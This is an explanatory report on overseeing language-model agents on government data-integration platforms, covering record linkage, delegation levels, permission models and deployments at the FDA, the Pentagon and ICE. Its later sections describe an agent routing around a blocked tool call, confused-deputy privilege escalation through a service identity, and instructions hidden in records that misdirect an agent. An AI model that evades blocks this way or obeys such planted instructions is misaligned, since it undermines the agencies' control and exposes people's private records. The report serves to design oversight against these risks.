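# Oversight of language-model agents in government data-integration platforms

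## Joined government databases and the agents that use them

A data-integration platform is software that joins records from several databases so that people can search and act on them together. Governments use these platforms to combine records that different offices collected for different purposes, such as tax returns, benefit claims, addresses and deaths. Suppliers now also let customers run agents on the platforms. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that runs in a loop, chooses which tools to call and uses the results to choose its next step. Some agents can only look up records, while others can also change them, which can affect a person's income.

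A hypothetical state benefits agency has a platform that joins tax, benefits, address and death records for 2 million people. Its agent can search all four sets of records. Depending on how the agency has set it up, the agent can also suspend payments directly or propose suspensions for a caseworker to accept or reject.

An agency like this has an ordinary reason to join records, which is to prevent improper payments. GAO, the US federal audit office, writes *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) for managers across the government. It defines an improper payment as one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. It lists a programme's lack of a database for confirming eligibility as one risk factor. For example, a benefits office may keep paying a pension after the recipient dies because the death is recorded only in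 another organisation's records.

### From source databases to one record per person

The source databases form the bottom layer, and their owners keep running them as before. Foundry, the commercial data-integration platform of the American company Palantir, illustrates the layers above them. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, which a language model drafted and company engineers reviewed, describes the platform's parts in order. Connectors bring data in from the source systems, on a schedule or as a continuous stream, and store it in datasets, which are mostly tables. Programs that Palantir calls transforms clean those tables and produce new ones. The platform records how it produced each table.

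The copying schedule affects how out of date search results can be. If the benefits agency copies the death register every Sunday, a search on Friday returns the register as it stood on Sunday and misses a correction the registrar made on Tuesday.

Someone must then work out which rows concern the same person. *Record linkage*, from the US research organisation NORC, defines this task as identifying records that refer to the same person or entity in two or more sources and combining them. Merging is technically trivial where all the databases share an identifier, according to *Privacy preserving record linkage in the context of a national statistics institute*. Often the databases do not share one. *Data Dives 5 Record Linkage*, from the National Center for State Courts, gives the example of a "John Doe" in one court table and a "Jon Doe" in another, which the software should flag as a likely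 match.

When records lack a reliable common number, agencies generally use probabilistic linking, which Statistics Canada's *Reports on Special Business Projects* traces to a framework Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because of typing errors and name changes. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

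Suppose the benefits agency compares a death record with one of its 2 million benefit records, so that the odds start at about 1 to 2 million. With made-up but plausible values:

- The surname agrees (*m* = 0.95, *u* = 0.001), which multiplies the odds by 950.
- The date of birth agrees (*m* = 0.97, *u* = 0.00004), which multiplies them by 24,250.
- The first name differs (*m* = 0.9, *u* = 0.01), which multiplies them by about 0.1.

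The product is roughly 2.3 million, and the final odds are about 1.16 to 1, or a 54% chance that the dead person and the pensioner are the same. If the first name had also matched, the odds would have passed 1,000 to 1. The calculation also treats the fields as independent. That assumption fails for twins, who usually share a surname and a birthday and so could produce this same pattern of matches.

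The agency has to choose a threshold for merging records. A low threshold merges different people's records, while a high one leaves a single person's records separate. Once the software has merged two records, a later search returns one person with one date of death. Neither a person nor an agent searching the platform will see the 54% unless the designers chose to keep it with the merged record.

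Next comes the ontology, the platform's model of the people, things, links and permitted actions that its raw tables describe. Palantir's *Core concepts* explains the idea by comparison with an ordinary table, and the comparison carries over to the benefits agency:

| In a table | In the ontology | At the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Object type | Person |
| Row | Object | One pensioner |
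| Column | Property | Date of birth |
| Join | Link type | Person receives payment |
| (none) | Action type | Suspend payment |

The last row has no counterpart because a database table holds facts, while an ontology also lists what users may do to them. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* describes the data as the nouns of an organisation and the actions as its verbs. Microsoft also offers an ontology feature, still in preview, with entity types, properties and relationships for both people and AI agents to use.

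The top layer consists of applications, including search pages, maps, dashboards, forms and chat assistants. A decision that someone makes in an application becomes an action, which may change only the platform's own version of a record or may write to one or more outside systems. In Palantir's example of a fictional manufacturer, one approved plan goes to a warehouse system immediately, to three business-management systems through their own connectors, and to a planning system as a file that it reads later. A decision to suspend a benefit could likewise reach the payment system, the correspondence system and the case file at different times.

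Joining the databases removes a check that perhaps nobody recognized as one. Before the join, a caseworker at the invented agency who wanted a tax return had to ask the tax authority, where an official could ask why or refuse. Officials at the address register and the death register also decided on requests for their own records. Now one request reaches all four sets of records, and whoever configures the platform makes decisions that several agencies used to make. Someone who starts with only an address can learn who lives there, what they earn and which benefits they draw. An agent makes this even faster, because it can follow one query with dozens more before the caseworker has read anything.

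### One run of the agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, notes that no consensus exists on what defines an AI agent. The mechanics are less disputed. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's programming agent, and Anthropic documents much the same cycle for its own. At the benefits agency a run might go like this:

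1. A caseworker types a request: find people with a death record who still received a payment last month.
2. The software around the model puts the request into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
3. The model produces text, which is either an answer or a request to call a tool. Here it requests a search for people with both a recorded death and a current payment.
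4. The software runs the search. The platform returns three people, and the software adds those rows to the prompt.
5. The model, working from the longer prompt, requests a second search, this time of the three people's tax records. One of them signed a tax return four months after the recorded date of death.
6. The model requests the suspension tool for the other two. After the software has returned the result, the model writes a closing message that explains why it left out the third.

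The model writes a request, and ordinary software runs or blocks it, so the model never accesses a database directly. An agency can place a check between the request and its execution that does not depend on the model's judgement. A blocked request does not necessarily end the run, however. According to Anthropic, when software blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. At the benefits agency, a model blocked from searching the tax records might search the address records for the same clue.

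The caseworker also sees much less information than the model receives. The rows from every search are added to the prompt, but the closing message briefly summarizes them. Bolin notes that a programming agent's output is not limited to its final message, because its tool calls can alter files. The suspended payments are likewise part of the agent's output, and a caseworker who reads only the closing message sees just a description of them.

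A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the prompt nears that limit during a long run, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. For example, if a caseworker began with "leave out anyone with an open appeal", that instruction could be gone by the two-hundredth record. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the software includes with every request.

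A run also doesn't need a caseworker to start it. Palantir's *AIP architecture*, which covers the company's tools for running language models on Foundry, lists automations that start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as new data arriving. Palantir's *Pro-code agents* describes agents that developers write in code and that can read and write ontology data. It recommends starting them from an automation. The invented agency could run its search every night on the latest deaths, with nobody waiting for the answer.

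### Query rights and action rights

Query rights are permission to read or search data. Action rights are permission to change records or cause effects outside the conversation, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment. In the run above, steps 3 to 5 need only query rights, and step 6 needs an action right.

Real products also separate querying data from editing it. Palantir's *Tools* describes an "object query" tool that lets a chatbot filter and total records and follow the links between them, but only for object types the builder has selected. A separate "action" tool can edit the ontology, and the builder chooses whether it runs automatically or only after the user confirms.

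Other tools are harder to classify as query or action tools. The same list includes a tool that calls any function on the platform. A function may only read data, or it may create and delete objects or contact an outside system, so permission to call it is a query right or an action right depending on its code. Anthropic's software runs read-only tools in parallel and state-changing tools one at a time, but it relies on developers to mark custom tools as read-only. An agency that wants to know what its agent can change therefore has to check what each tool's code does.

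IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. The benefits agency's two settings both end in suspended payments, but they differ in autonomy because a caseworker must approve the suspension in one, while the agent suspends payments through its own tool call in the other.

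Query rights carry risks of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends never giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can search the tax and benefit records of 2 million people goes against that advice even if it never suspends a payment.

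### Oversight as four abilities

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm. It is therefore more useful to ask what an agency can do than whom it has put in charge. Oversight of an agent here means the ability to prevent, notice, reconstruct and correct its operations.

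Preventing means stopping a search or a change before it takes effect. Noticing means that someone learns of an operation that needs attention in time to act. If suspensions double in a week at the benefits agency, a supervisor should hear of it before pensioners start calling. Reconstructing means establishing afterwards what happened, including who or what started the run, which records the agent read, which match linked the death to the pensioner, and under what authority the payment stopped. Correcting means fixing the record and everything that followed from the error, so that the pensioner gets the missed money and the false date of death does not come back with Sunday's copy.

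Three of these closely resemble controls used in ordinary risk management. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types*, for example, divides controls into preventative, detective and corrective ones, rates preventative controls as the most effective, and notes that detection needs a corrective control to follow it. GAO also emphasises putting preventive controls first. Such schemes usually treat reconstruction as part of detection. With agents it should be a separate category, because an agency can notice that a pension was wrongly suspended without learning why. If the cause was a loose matching threshold, other people have lost their payments for the same reason, and an agency that cannot trace the first case will correct only that case.

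One person rarely has all four abilities. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to a redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A caseworker can reject one proposed suspension but cannot see that the matching has gone wrong across the state, and the analyst who can see this may have no authority to restore anyone's payment.

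The four abilities also matter to different degrees for query rights and action rights. The agency can reverse a suspension and pay the arrears, although the rent may be overdue by then. It cannot undo the disclosure of a tax return. Oversight of searches therefore depends almost entirely on prevention, with notice and reconstruction to limit what follows. When an agent changes records, a good deal depends on how quickly and completely the agency can undo the changes.

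## What agencies have deployed and how much the agents may do

The benefits agency is hypothetical, so it is easy to state what its agent may do. Real agencies publish much less about their agents. Their announcements use the word "agent" both for a saved instruction that drafts memos and for software that monitors intelligence feeds around the clock, so readers can learn little from the word alone about what a system may query or what actions it may take. A more useful comparison is how far each system can take a task before a person has to act.

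### A scale of delegation

Five levels are enough to describe the systems below:

| Level | What the model does | Rights it needs | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Condenses, drafts or extracts from text that someone supplies | None | Condenses a case file that a caseworker uploaded |
| Search | Chooses its own queries and reads the results | Query | Finds people with both a death record and a current payment |
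| Propose | Recommends a specific change, which a person then makes with their own tools | Usually query | Lists two payments that a caseworker should suspend |
| Act after approval | Submits a change that the software holds until a person accepts it | Query and action | Prepares two suspensions that take effect when a caseworker clicks "accept" |
| Act alone | Makes a change that nobody approves individually | Query and action | Suspends both payments |

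"Propose" and "act after approval" can look identical on a caseworker's screen, since both show a suggested suspension. But an agent that can only propose has no tool for stopping a payment, so payments continue if nobody reads its list. An agent that acts after approval has that tool, and a mistake in configuring the approval step would let it stop payments without approval. The benefits agency's accept-or-reject setting is "act after approval".

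One system can also sit at several levels, as Palantir's chatbots do depending on whether their builder requires confirmation for actions.

The level of delegation does not depend on whether the software is an agent. An office could send each incoming letter to a language model once and file it, without human approval, under whatever category the model returns. That program has no loop and the model chooses no tools, but it still acts without human approval. The level of delegation also differs from the stakes. A bad summary of an arrest warrant can send officers to the wrong house, while the worst mistake of an agent that files travel forms without approval may be little more serious than a wrong hotel booking.

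Five US systems have enough on the public record for at least a rough placement:

| System | Level the record supports | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa with HALO, at the drug regulator | Summarise and propose, with search beginning in May 2026 | How much Elsa can search, and whether its custom agents can change anything |
| Agent Designer on GenAI.mil, at the Pentagon | Summarise | Whether the agents can search the Pentagon's joined data |
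| Agent Network, at the Pentagon | Search and propose, as announced | Whether commanders already use it, and what it may change |
| ELITE, at the immigration enforcement agency | Summarise | Whether a language model contributes to its maps and scores |
| Tip processing, at the same agency | Summarise, possibly act alone | Whether staff check a tip's category before it takes effect |

### Elsa and HALO at the drug regulator

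The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, lists its first uses, including summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels and identifying high-priority targets for inspection. Some reviewers called it clunky, and it sometimes made up studies. Staff had to gather and enter the material themselves, so Elsa had no query rights. It could still propose, because suggesting an inspection target counts as a proposal even when staff supply the documents.

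In May 2026 FDA released Elsa 4.0 together with a data-integration platform, HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). According to FDA, HALO consolidates more than 40 data sources, systems and portals for applications and submissions from all the agency's centres. Its records are usually linked by a product or an application, whereas the benefits agency links its records by person.

Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. The reviewer may need earlier internal submissions, the clearances of similar devices, clinical evidence and reports of problems with devices already on the market. Each used to require a search in a separate system. With Elsa connected to HALO, the reviewer could query all of them at once.

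It is less clear how much of that connection existed at launch. The FDA announced that it had begun integrating Elsa and HALO so that staff could query data without uploading documents to each chat. Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer, said both that Elsa "will soon become" the main way into the agency's data and that "Elsa sits on top of our data" now. Athni describes the integration as complete. The FDA's word "began" supports a more cautious reading, in which Elsa moved from summarising to searching some of the data in May and was due to reach the rest later.

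It is harder to establish which actions the agents may take. Elsa 4.0 lets staff create custom agents, but the FDA listed this as one of eight features and did not specify which tools the agents can call. It also said that staff can "build workflows", a term that could cover different levels of delegation, from running three searches and drafting a memo to changing the status of a company's application.

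The FDA said that its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation". Taken literally, this rules out an agent that acts alone. It doesn't establish whether the software blocks unverified changes or the agency expects its staff to check them. The two arrangements would fail in different ways, especially when staff are short of time. Athni notes that the FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and warns that sudden cuts could leave too few people to check Elsa's output.

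Later reports do not establish where Elsa falls on the scale. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. By November, under an executive order, the agency was writing "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026). This change does not expand what Elsa may do, but anyone looking for recent documents about it has to search for both terms.

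### Agents that Pentagon staff build themselves

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025. It offers commercial language models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

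Since March 2026 staff have also been able to build agents on the portal without programming. They describe the task in ordinary language, and Google's Agent Designer sets up the agent. Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives modest examples, such as drafting notes before a meeting or breaking a large project into a checklist. The Department of War's more ambitious *Launch of Agent Designer* promises agents that carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and can be shared with a whole team. It also suggests that comptrollers could build apps to analyse financial data.

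Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil within about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). The portal then had 1.2 million users, or roughly one agent for every twelve users. In June its operator, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, reported more than 1.6 million users and "hundreds of thousands" of agents (CDAO, 2026).

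These figures count the agents people made, whether or not anyone still uses them, and they probably include many that are agents only in name. A saved instruction that turns meeting notes into action items, for example, can run in one pass without choosing a tool or acting on a result. An assistant that reads several files, decides what is missing and looks for it would meet the stricter definition. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the total is a poor measure of how much work the department has delegated. Glassman also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains.

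The department built these agents faster than it developed rules for them. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out seven priority projects. One of them, Enterprise Agents, is meant to produce a playbook for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. The strategy gave each project six months, until early July, to hold its first demonstration with users. About three months before that deadline, staff had already built more than 100,000 agents.

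### Whether those agents can search the War Data Platform

An agent that drafts from uploaded files is at the first level of the scale. It would move up to "search" if it could query the Pentagon's own data-integration platform, the War Data Platform, which was called Advana until January 2026. According to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), the platform draws on 437 source systems from at least 55 military and federal organisations, and in May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes of data.

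The department intends to let agents use the platform. The memorandum that renamed it, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), makes access for "agentic AI and other applications" a central purpose and assigns a team to help organisations across the department connect new agents themselves. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says the accompanying AI strategy contains "aggressive data-access mandates".

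The best evidence that GenAI.mil already connects to the platform's data is an August slide deck, *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, in which Olness (2026) writes that this integration "is happening now on the unclassified network". According to the slides, builders can connect custom agents directly to the platform, where the AI inherits the user's permissions. An engineer could ask in one request for the material requirements in a military standard, along with the procurement history and average cost of the parts.

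There are several reasons to be careful with Olness's slides. Olness works for the office that manages military standards, which uses the two systems but does not run them. The slides label their main example of an agent, which would check a contractor's proposal against the failure history of its parts, as "visionary". A backup slide also includes the prompt that started the work on the brief, which suggests that a language model wrote at least some of the text. A model that drafts from plans and announcements can easily describe something planned as already in use.

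The operators have been more reserved in their statements. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said in May that the office was still working to make sure the platform could support the department's AI tools. In June the office moved a search engine for more than 50,000 policy documents from the platform to GenAI.mil, but this did not open the platform's other data to agents. When the department added ChatGPT in August, it listed chat, files, projects and custom assistants as the core features and said that others would follow.

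Based on this evidence, the connection is planned and may work for some users. It is unclear whether an ordinary employee's agent can query the platform today. The operators could settle this by listing the datasets that agents can reach.

A working connection could give query rights to a very large number of agents at once, including ones built to draft memos. Olness warns that an AI tool that rapidly combines unclassified datasets can produce a picture that is itself classified. The slides also prohibit entering personal or health information, although they list personnel data among the platform's contents.

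Errors in the platform's data would also affect the agents. The inspector general found that the office running the platform had connected 78 of 387 non-financial source systems without the required data-sharing agreements. The office also had no checks that the data it received from those systems was accurate and complete. The audit did not examine agents, but an agent with query rights would read the same data and could repeat errors or gaps in confident-sounding text. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that the department's new approach to auditing its finances also depends on the platform.

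### Agent Network and military command systems

Agent Network is much closer to a true agent system than most of what GenAI.mil's users build, and it deals with far more serious decisions. The Department of War announced its launch in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners.

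As described, the agents search and propose options. They scan continuously, so no person starts each search, as someone would by asking an assistant a question. The agents, or the people who configure them, select what to bring to a commander's attention. The commander can choose freely among the options presented but does not see those the agents left out.

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out the most alarming kind of autonomous action but leaves open whether the agents may take smaller ones, such as adding a name to a list of possible targets, updating a record in an operational system or redirecting a surveillance drone. Each of these would require action rights and could influence a later decision to strike. In its announcement, the department promises testing, operational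 evaluation and oversight, but it doesn't list the tools that the agents may call.

It is also uncertain how much of the system is in use. The announcement is written in the present tense, but CDAO describes a phased approach that begins with a framework for agents and delivers the first targeting agents "within the first year". In May, Federal News Network described the project as aimed at embedding agents in command systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and battle-management platform. Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), but that figure measures adoption of the platform, not of agents.

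Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites an intelligence security official in the department who is not directly involved in Agent Network. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was talking about agents across the department, so the concern applies to the hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil at least as much as to Agent Network.

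These projects have become harder to follow from outside. President Trump ordered a rebranding of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which now goes by the initials SIO. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to share as much with the public as it had under its old name.

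### Two language-model tools in immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* first described it in January 2026, using internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. The tool maps possible deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. ICE also uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live.

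*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said that new recruits could open it before completing their background checks.

The government describes ELITE more narrowly. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The inventory lists ELITE as using generative AI to help officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The department decided ELITE was not "high-impact", a category that requires extra safeguards, because it produces only "normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and is not a principal basis for significant decisions.

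The two accounts are partly compatible. A language model could read a warrant and return the address in a standard format, while ordinary software could draw the map and calculate the address's score, just as it can weigh names and birthdays in record linkage. But officers who use the map to choose a neighbourhood are doing more with ELITE than the official description suggests. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found in September that the public record still lacked details of the tool's precise data sources, accuracy, safeguards for human review and actual role in arrests.

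By these descriptions, ELITE is not an agent. An agent might, for example, notice that two addresses conflict and search a third database to resolve the conflict. The inventory describes extraction, which belongs at the "summarise" level. ELITE is therefore mainly evidence about joined data and the people who search it. It also shows that a low level of delegation does not guarantee low risk, because its results can lead armed officers to someone's home.

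ICE's processing of public tips uses a language model more directly. According to FedScoop, a Palantir tool uses commercially available models to review and categorise incoming tips, which saves staff time. The model categorises each tip in a single pass, so this tool is not an agent either. How much ICE delegates to the model depends on how staff use the categories. If an employee reads every tip and the category is only a suggestion, the model proposes. If the category determines which tips staff read first, or whether they read some at all, the model's output takes effect before anyone has approved it. It is unclear from FedScoop's account of the inventory which arrangement ICE uses.

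A third Palantir product in the same inventory may be closer to an agent than either of these. It helps ICE's programmers find software faults, query databases and analyse system metrics. Programming assistants often run in a loop, as OpenAI's does, and one that can query databases could well have its own permission to query them. FedScoop's description is too brief to confirm that either is true of this product.

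ICE's chief information officer said in May 2026 that the agency's use of agents was minimal. This is consistent with the inventory's entries for ELITE and for tips, where language models do narrow tasks within larger systems. The FBI has also been hesitant about agents. The Pentagon's figures from the same spring suggest far greater use, but the difference is partly due to how agents are counted. It might be much smaller if ICE and the Pentagon both counted every saved drafting instruction as an agent, or if both counted only software that chooses its own tools.

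### Two systems outside the United States

Unlike the systems above, Ukraine's Diia.AI delivers a government service directly to the public. The country's digital ministry launched it in September 2025 on Diia, the state's online services portal. It answers questions about services, and at launch it could provide one of them, a certificate of income. A person who asks for the certificate in the chat receives an official document based on the state's records of their earnings.

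Diia.AI therefore needs query rights to some tax data and a limited action right to issue a document. Issuing the certificate doesn't alter the income record behind it. The closest level is "act after approval", because the person's request for one specific document about themselves serves as the approval. This delegation is much narrower than the benefits agency's, where a caseworker's request can lead to changes for people who know nothing about it. It would widen if the service began to submit benefit claims or change a registered address.

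England's NHS Federated Data Platform resembles the American platforms more closely. NHS England awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir in November 2023. Hospitals use the platform to combine data on waiting lists, operating theatres and beds, and staff use it to schedule operations and plan discharges. These tasks involve both reading and changing records, so they show that a health service can run a joined platform that lets employees act on the data as well as view it. They give no basis for placing an agent on the scale, because hospital staff carry out the tasks.

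## Permissions: whose authority the agent uses

Permissions determine which records an agent can read or change, and in many designs they depend on who is using the agent. Two agents at the same level of delegation can have access to very different sets of records. For example, an agent that only searches might see the pensioners of a single county or everyone in the state.

Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency is cleared for one county, which has 50,000 of the 2 million people on the platform. Whether the agent stays within that county when answering the caseworker depends on how the agency grants staff access and whose access the agent uses.

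### Roles, attributes, markings and purposes

A role-based permission gives the same rights to everyone who holds a role. At the benefits agency, anyone with the caseworker role can open benefit claims. Roles are easy to administer but coarse, because the caseworker role alone would let any caseworker open claims from every county.

An attribute-based permission checks facts about the person and the record against a rule. If the rule requires the caseworker's county to match the claimant's, caseworkers in different counties see different claims even if they have the same role. Foundry can apply rules like this to individual rows. Two people who run the same function may therefore get different results, according to Palantir's *Permissions* page for functions.

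A marking-based permission depends on a label attached to the data. The agency could put a "tax" marking on all tax returns, and caseworkers who aren't members of that marking couldn't open them, whatever their role. Palantir's *Markings* gives the example of money-laundering investigations, where each case has its own marking so that only its investigators can see the evidence. To open a file, a person must be a member of every marking on it. Markings only restrict access, so a member of the tax marking still needs a role that covers the returns.

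A purpose-based permission ties access to a stated reason. The agency could create a purpose called "payments after death", link it to the death and benefit records, and give the caseworker access until the review ends in June. Palantir's *Privacy and Governance Whitepaper* (2024) describes this approach. Employees ask to join a purpose, and administrators can see its linked data, members and the date their access expires. Applying the limit to copies of the data depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and where copies went.

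Palantir calls roles a discretionary control, because anyone with the Owner role on a file can give that role to a colleague. It calls markings a mandatory control, because removing one requires a separate permission that the organisation manages centrally. An agent that ran with an owner's rights and had a tool for sharing files could grant roles to more people, but it could remove a marking only if the owner also held that separate permission.

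### The identity behind a request

When an agent's software sends a query to the platform, it attaches a token, a digital credential that the platform checks before answering. The token can represent the user, the agent or both:

| Arrangement | Rights that apply | Who the platform sees | Use at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated user identity | The user's, within the agent's scope | The caseworker | Questions in a chat |
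| On-behalf-of access | The user's, within the agent's scope | The caseworker and the agent | Questions in a chat, with clearer records |
| Service identity | The agent's own | The agent | A search that runs every night |

Under a delegated user identity, the agent acts with the rights of the person using it. Palantir's *Authentication and authorization* describes how outside agents can connect to Foundry this way. The user signs in and consents to the access the agent requests, and the resulting token is limited to that user's permissions. Palantir recommends this approach for interactive agents. Its *Execution mode settings* also lists the approach as the default for Logic functions, which builders assemble around a language model.

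A service identity is the agent's own account, with rights that do not depend on who is making the request. The software authenticates with an ID and a secret. No person needs to sign in, so this suits tasks that start automatically.

On-behalf-of access gives the agent the same rights as a delegated user identity but keeps the agent's identity separate from the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 specification from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes this kind of delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates a caseworker looks like the caseworker to the platform. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and both sides understand that it represents the caseworker. The distinction matters if a supervisor later needs to know whether a person or a program opened 900 tax returns.

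The technical standards for this are unfinished. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal to the same body, that the existing specifications lack one consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. When a decision passes from the platform to a payment system and a correspondence system, one system could record the agent while another records only the caseworker.

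Palantir's own agents get their credentials through a feature still in beta. According to Palantir's *Scoped permissions*, Foundry issues the credentials when a developer creates an agent from a template, so the developer need not put a secret in the agent's code. The agent's access is limited to its scope, which depends on the ontology the developer selected and on restrictions set for the underlying application. Those restrictions can limit the actions an agent may take, as Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* explains for outside agents.

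This removes a common weakness, since anyone who copies a secret out of a program's code can use it elsewhere. But a scope only limits what the agent can do at most. It doesn't determine whether the user's own limits also apply. In *Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, written to answer customers' questions after a webinar, Palantir warns that a server identity and a user identity "are not automatically the same". It recommends user sign-in or an explicit on-behalf-of design wherever row-level permissions must differ between users, and a narrow service identity for work without a user. It adds that some agent templates may still use a service user and tells builders to check.

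Without reading any code, an agency can test whether the agent applies caseworkers' county limits by having two caseworkers from different counties ask it the same question about the same pensioner. If both get an answer, the agent is not applying the limits.

An automation can act as a service identity under a person's name. According to Palantir's *Permissions* page for automations, an automation's actions run with its owner's rights, and both the edit history and the audit logs name the owner. If a supervisor with statewide access owns the nightly search, every run has statewide rights and every change appears under the supervisor's name. The rights stay the same whoever or whatever triggers the run. Palantir also lets a service user own an automation, so that the automation keeps working when an employee leaves.

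### Effective rights in one county

An agent's effective rights are the operations that the platform will actually carry out for it. Let *U* be the set of operations the user may perform and *A* the set within the agent's scope. Then:

- Under a delegated user identity or on-behalf-of access, effective rights = *U* ∩ *A*, the operations that appear in both sets.
- Under a service identity, effective rights = *A*, whoever asks.

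Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* presents the delegated rule the same way, with a diagram that shows it as the overlap of two circles. In its example, an administrator allows an application to update every employee's profile, but a person using the application still cannot update a colleague's profile unless they already have that right.

For the caseworker with clearance for one county, the two rules produce these results:

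| Operation | Caseworker's rights (*U*) | Agent's scope (*A*) | Delegated (*U* ∩ *A*) | Service identity (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim in the caseworker's county | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read a claim in another county | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suspend a payment in the caseworker's county | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend a payment in another county | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change a pensioner's bank details in the caseworker's county | Yes | No | No | No |

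With delegation, the caseworker can use the agent to read the records of about 50,000 people, compared with 2 million when the agent uses the service identity to answer the same question.

The last row shows why the agent needs its own scope even under delegation. The caseworker may change bank details, but the agency has decided that no agent should, so the agent can't do it for anyone. Microsoft similarly lets agents across its products request either kind of permission, but blocks a set of high-risk permissions for all of them.

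### How a service identity creates a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission.

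At the benefits agency, it could happen in an ordinary conversation:

1. The caseworker types an address in a neighbouring county and asks who lives there and what they earn.
2. The model requests a search of the address and tax records.
3. The platform checks the agent's service identity, finds that it may read the whole state, and returns the rows.
4. The model summarises them for the caseworker.

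The platform's check worked as designed, but it tested the agent's permissions instead of the caseworker's. No software compared the caseworker's county with the county of the address. The agent would answer whether the caseworker had mistyped a postcode or was looking up a former spouse. If the agent's scope included suspensions, the caseworker could also stop a payment in the other county. Instructions hidden in a record could misdirect the agent in the same way, without the caseworker intending it.

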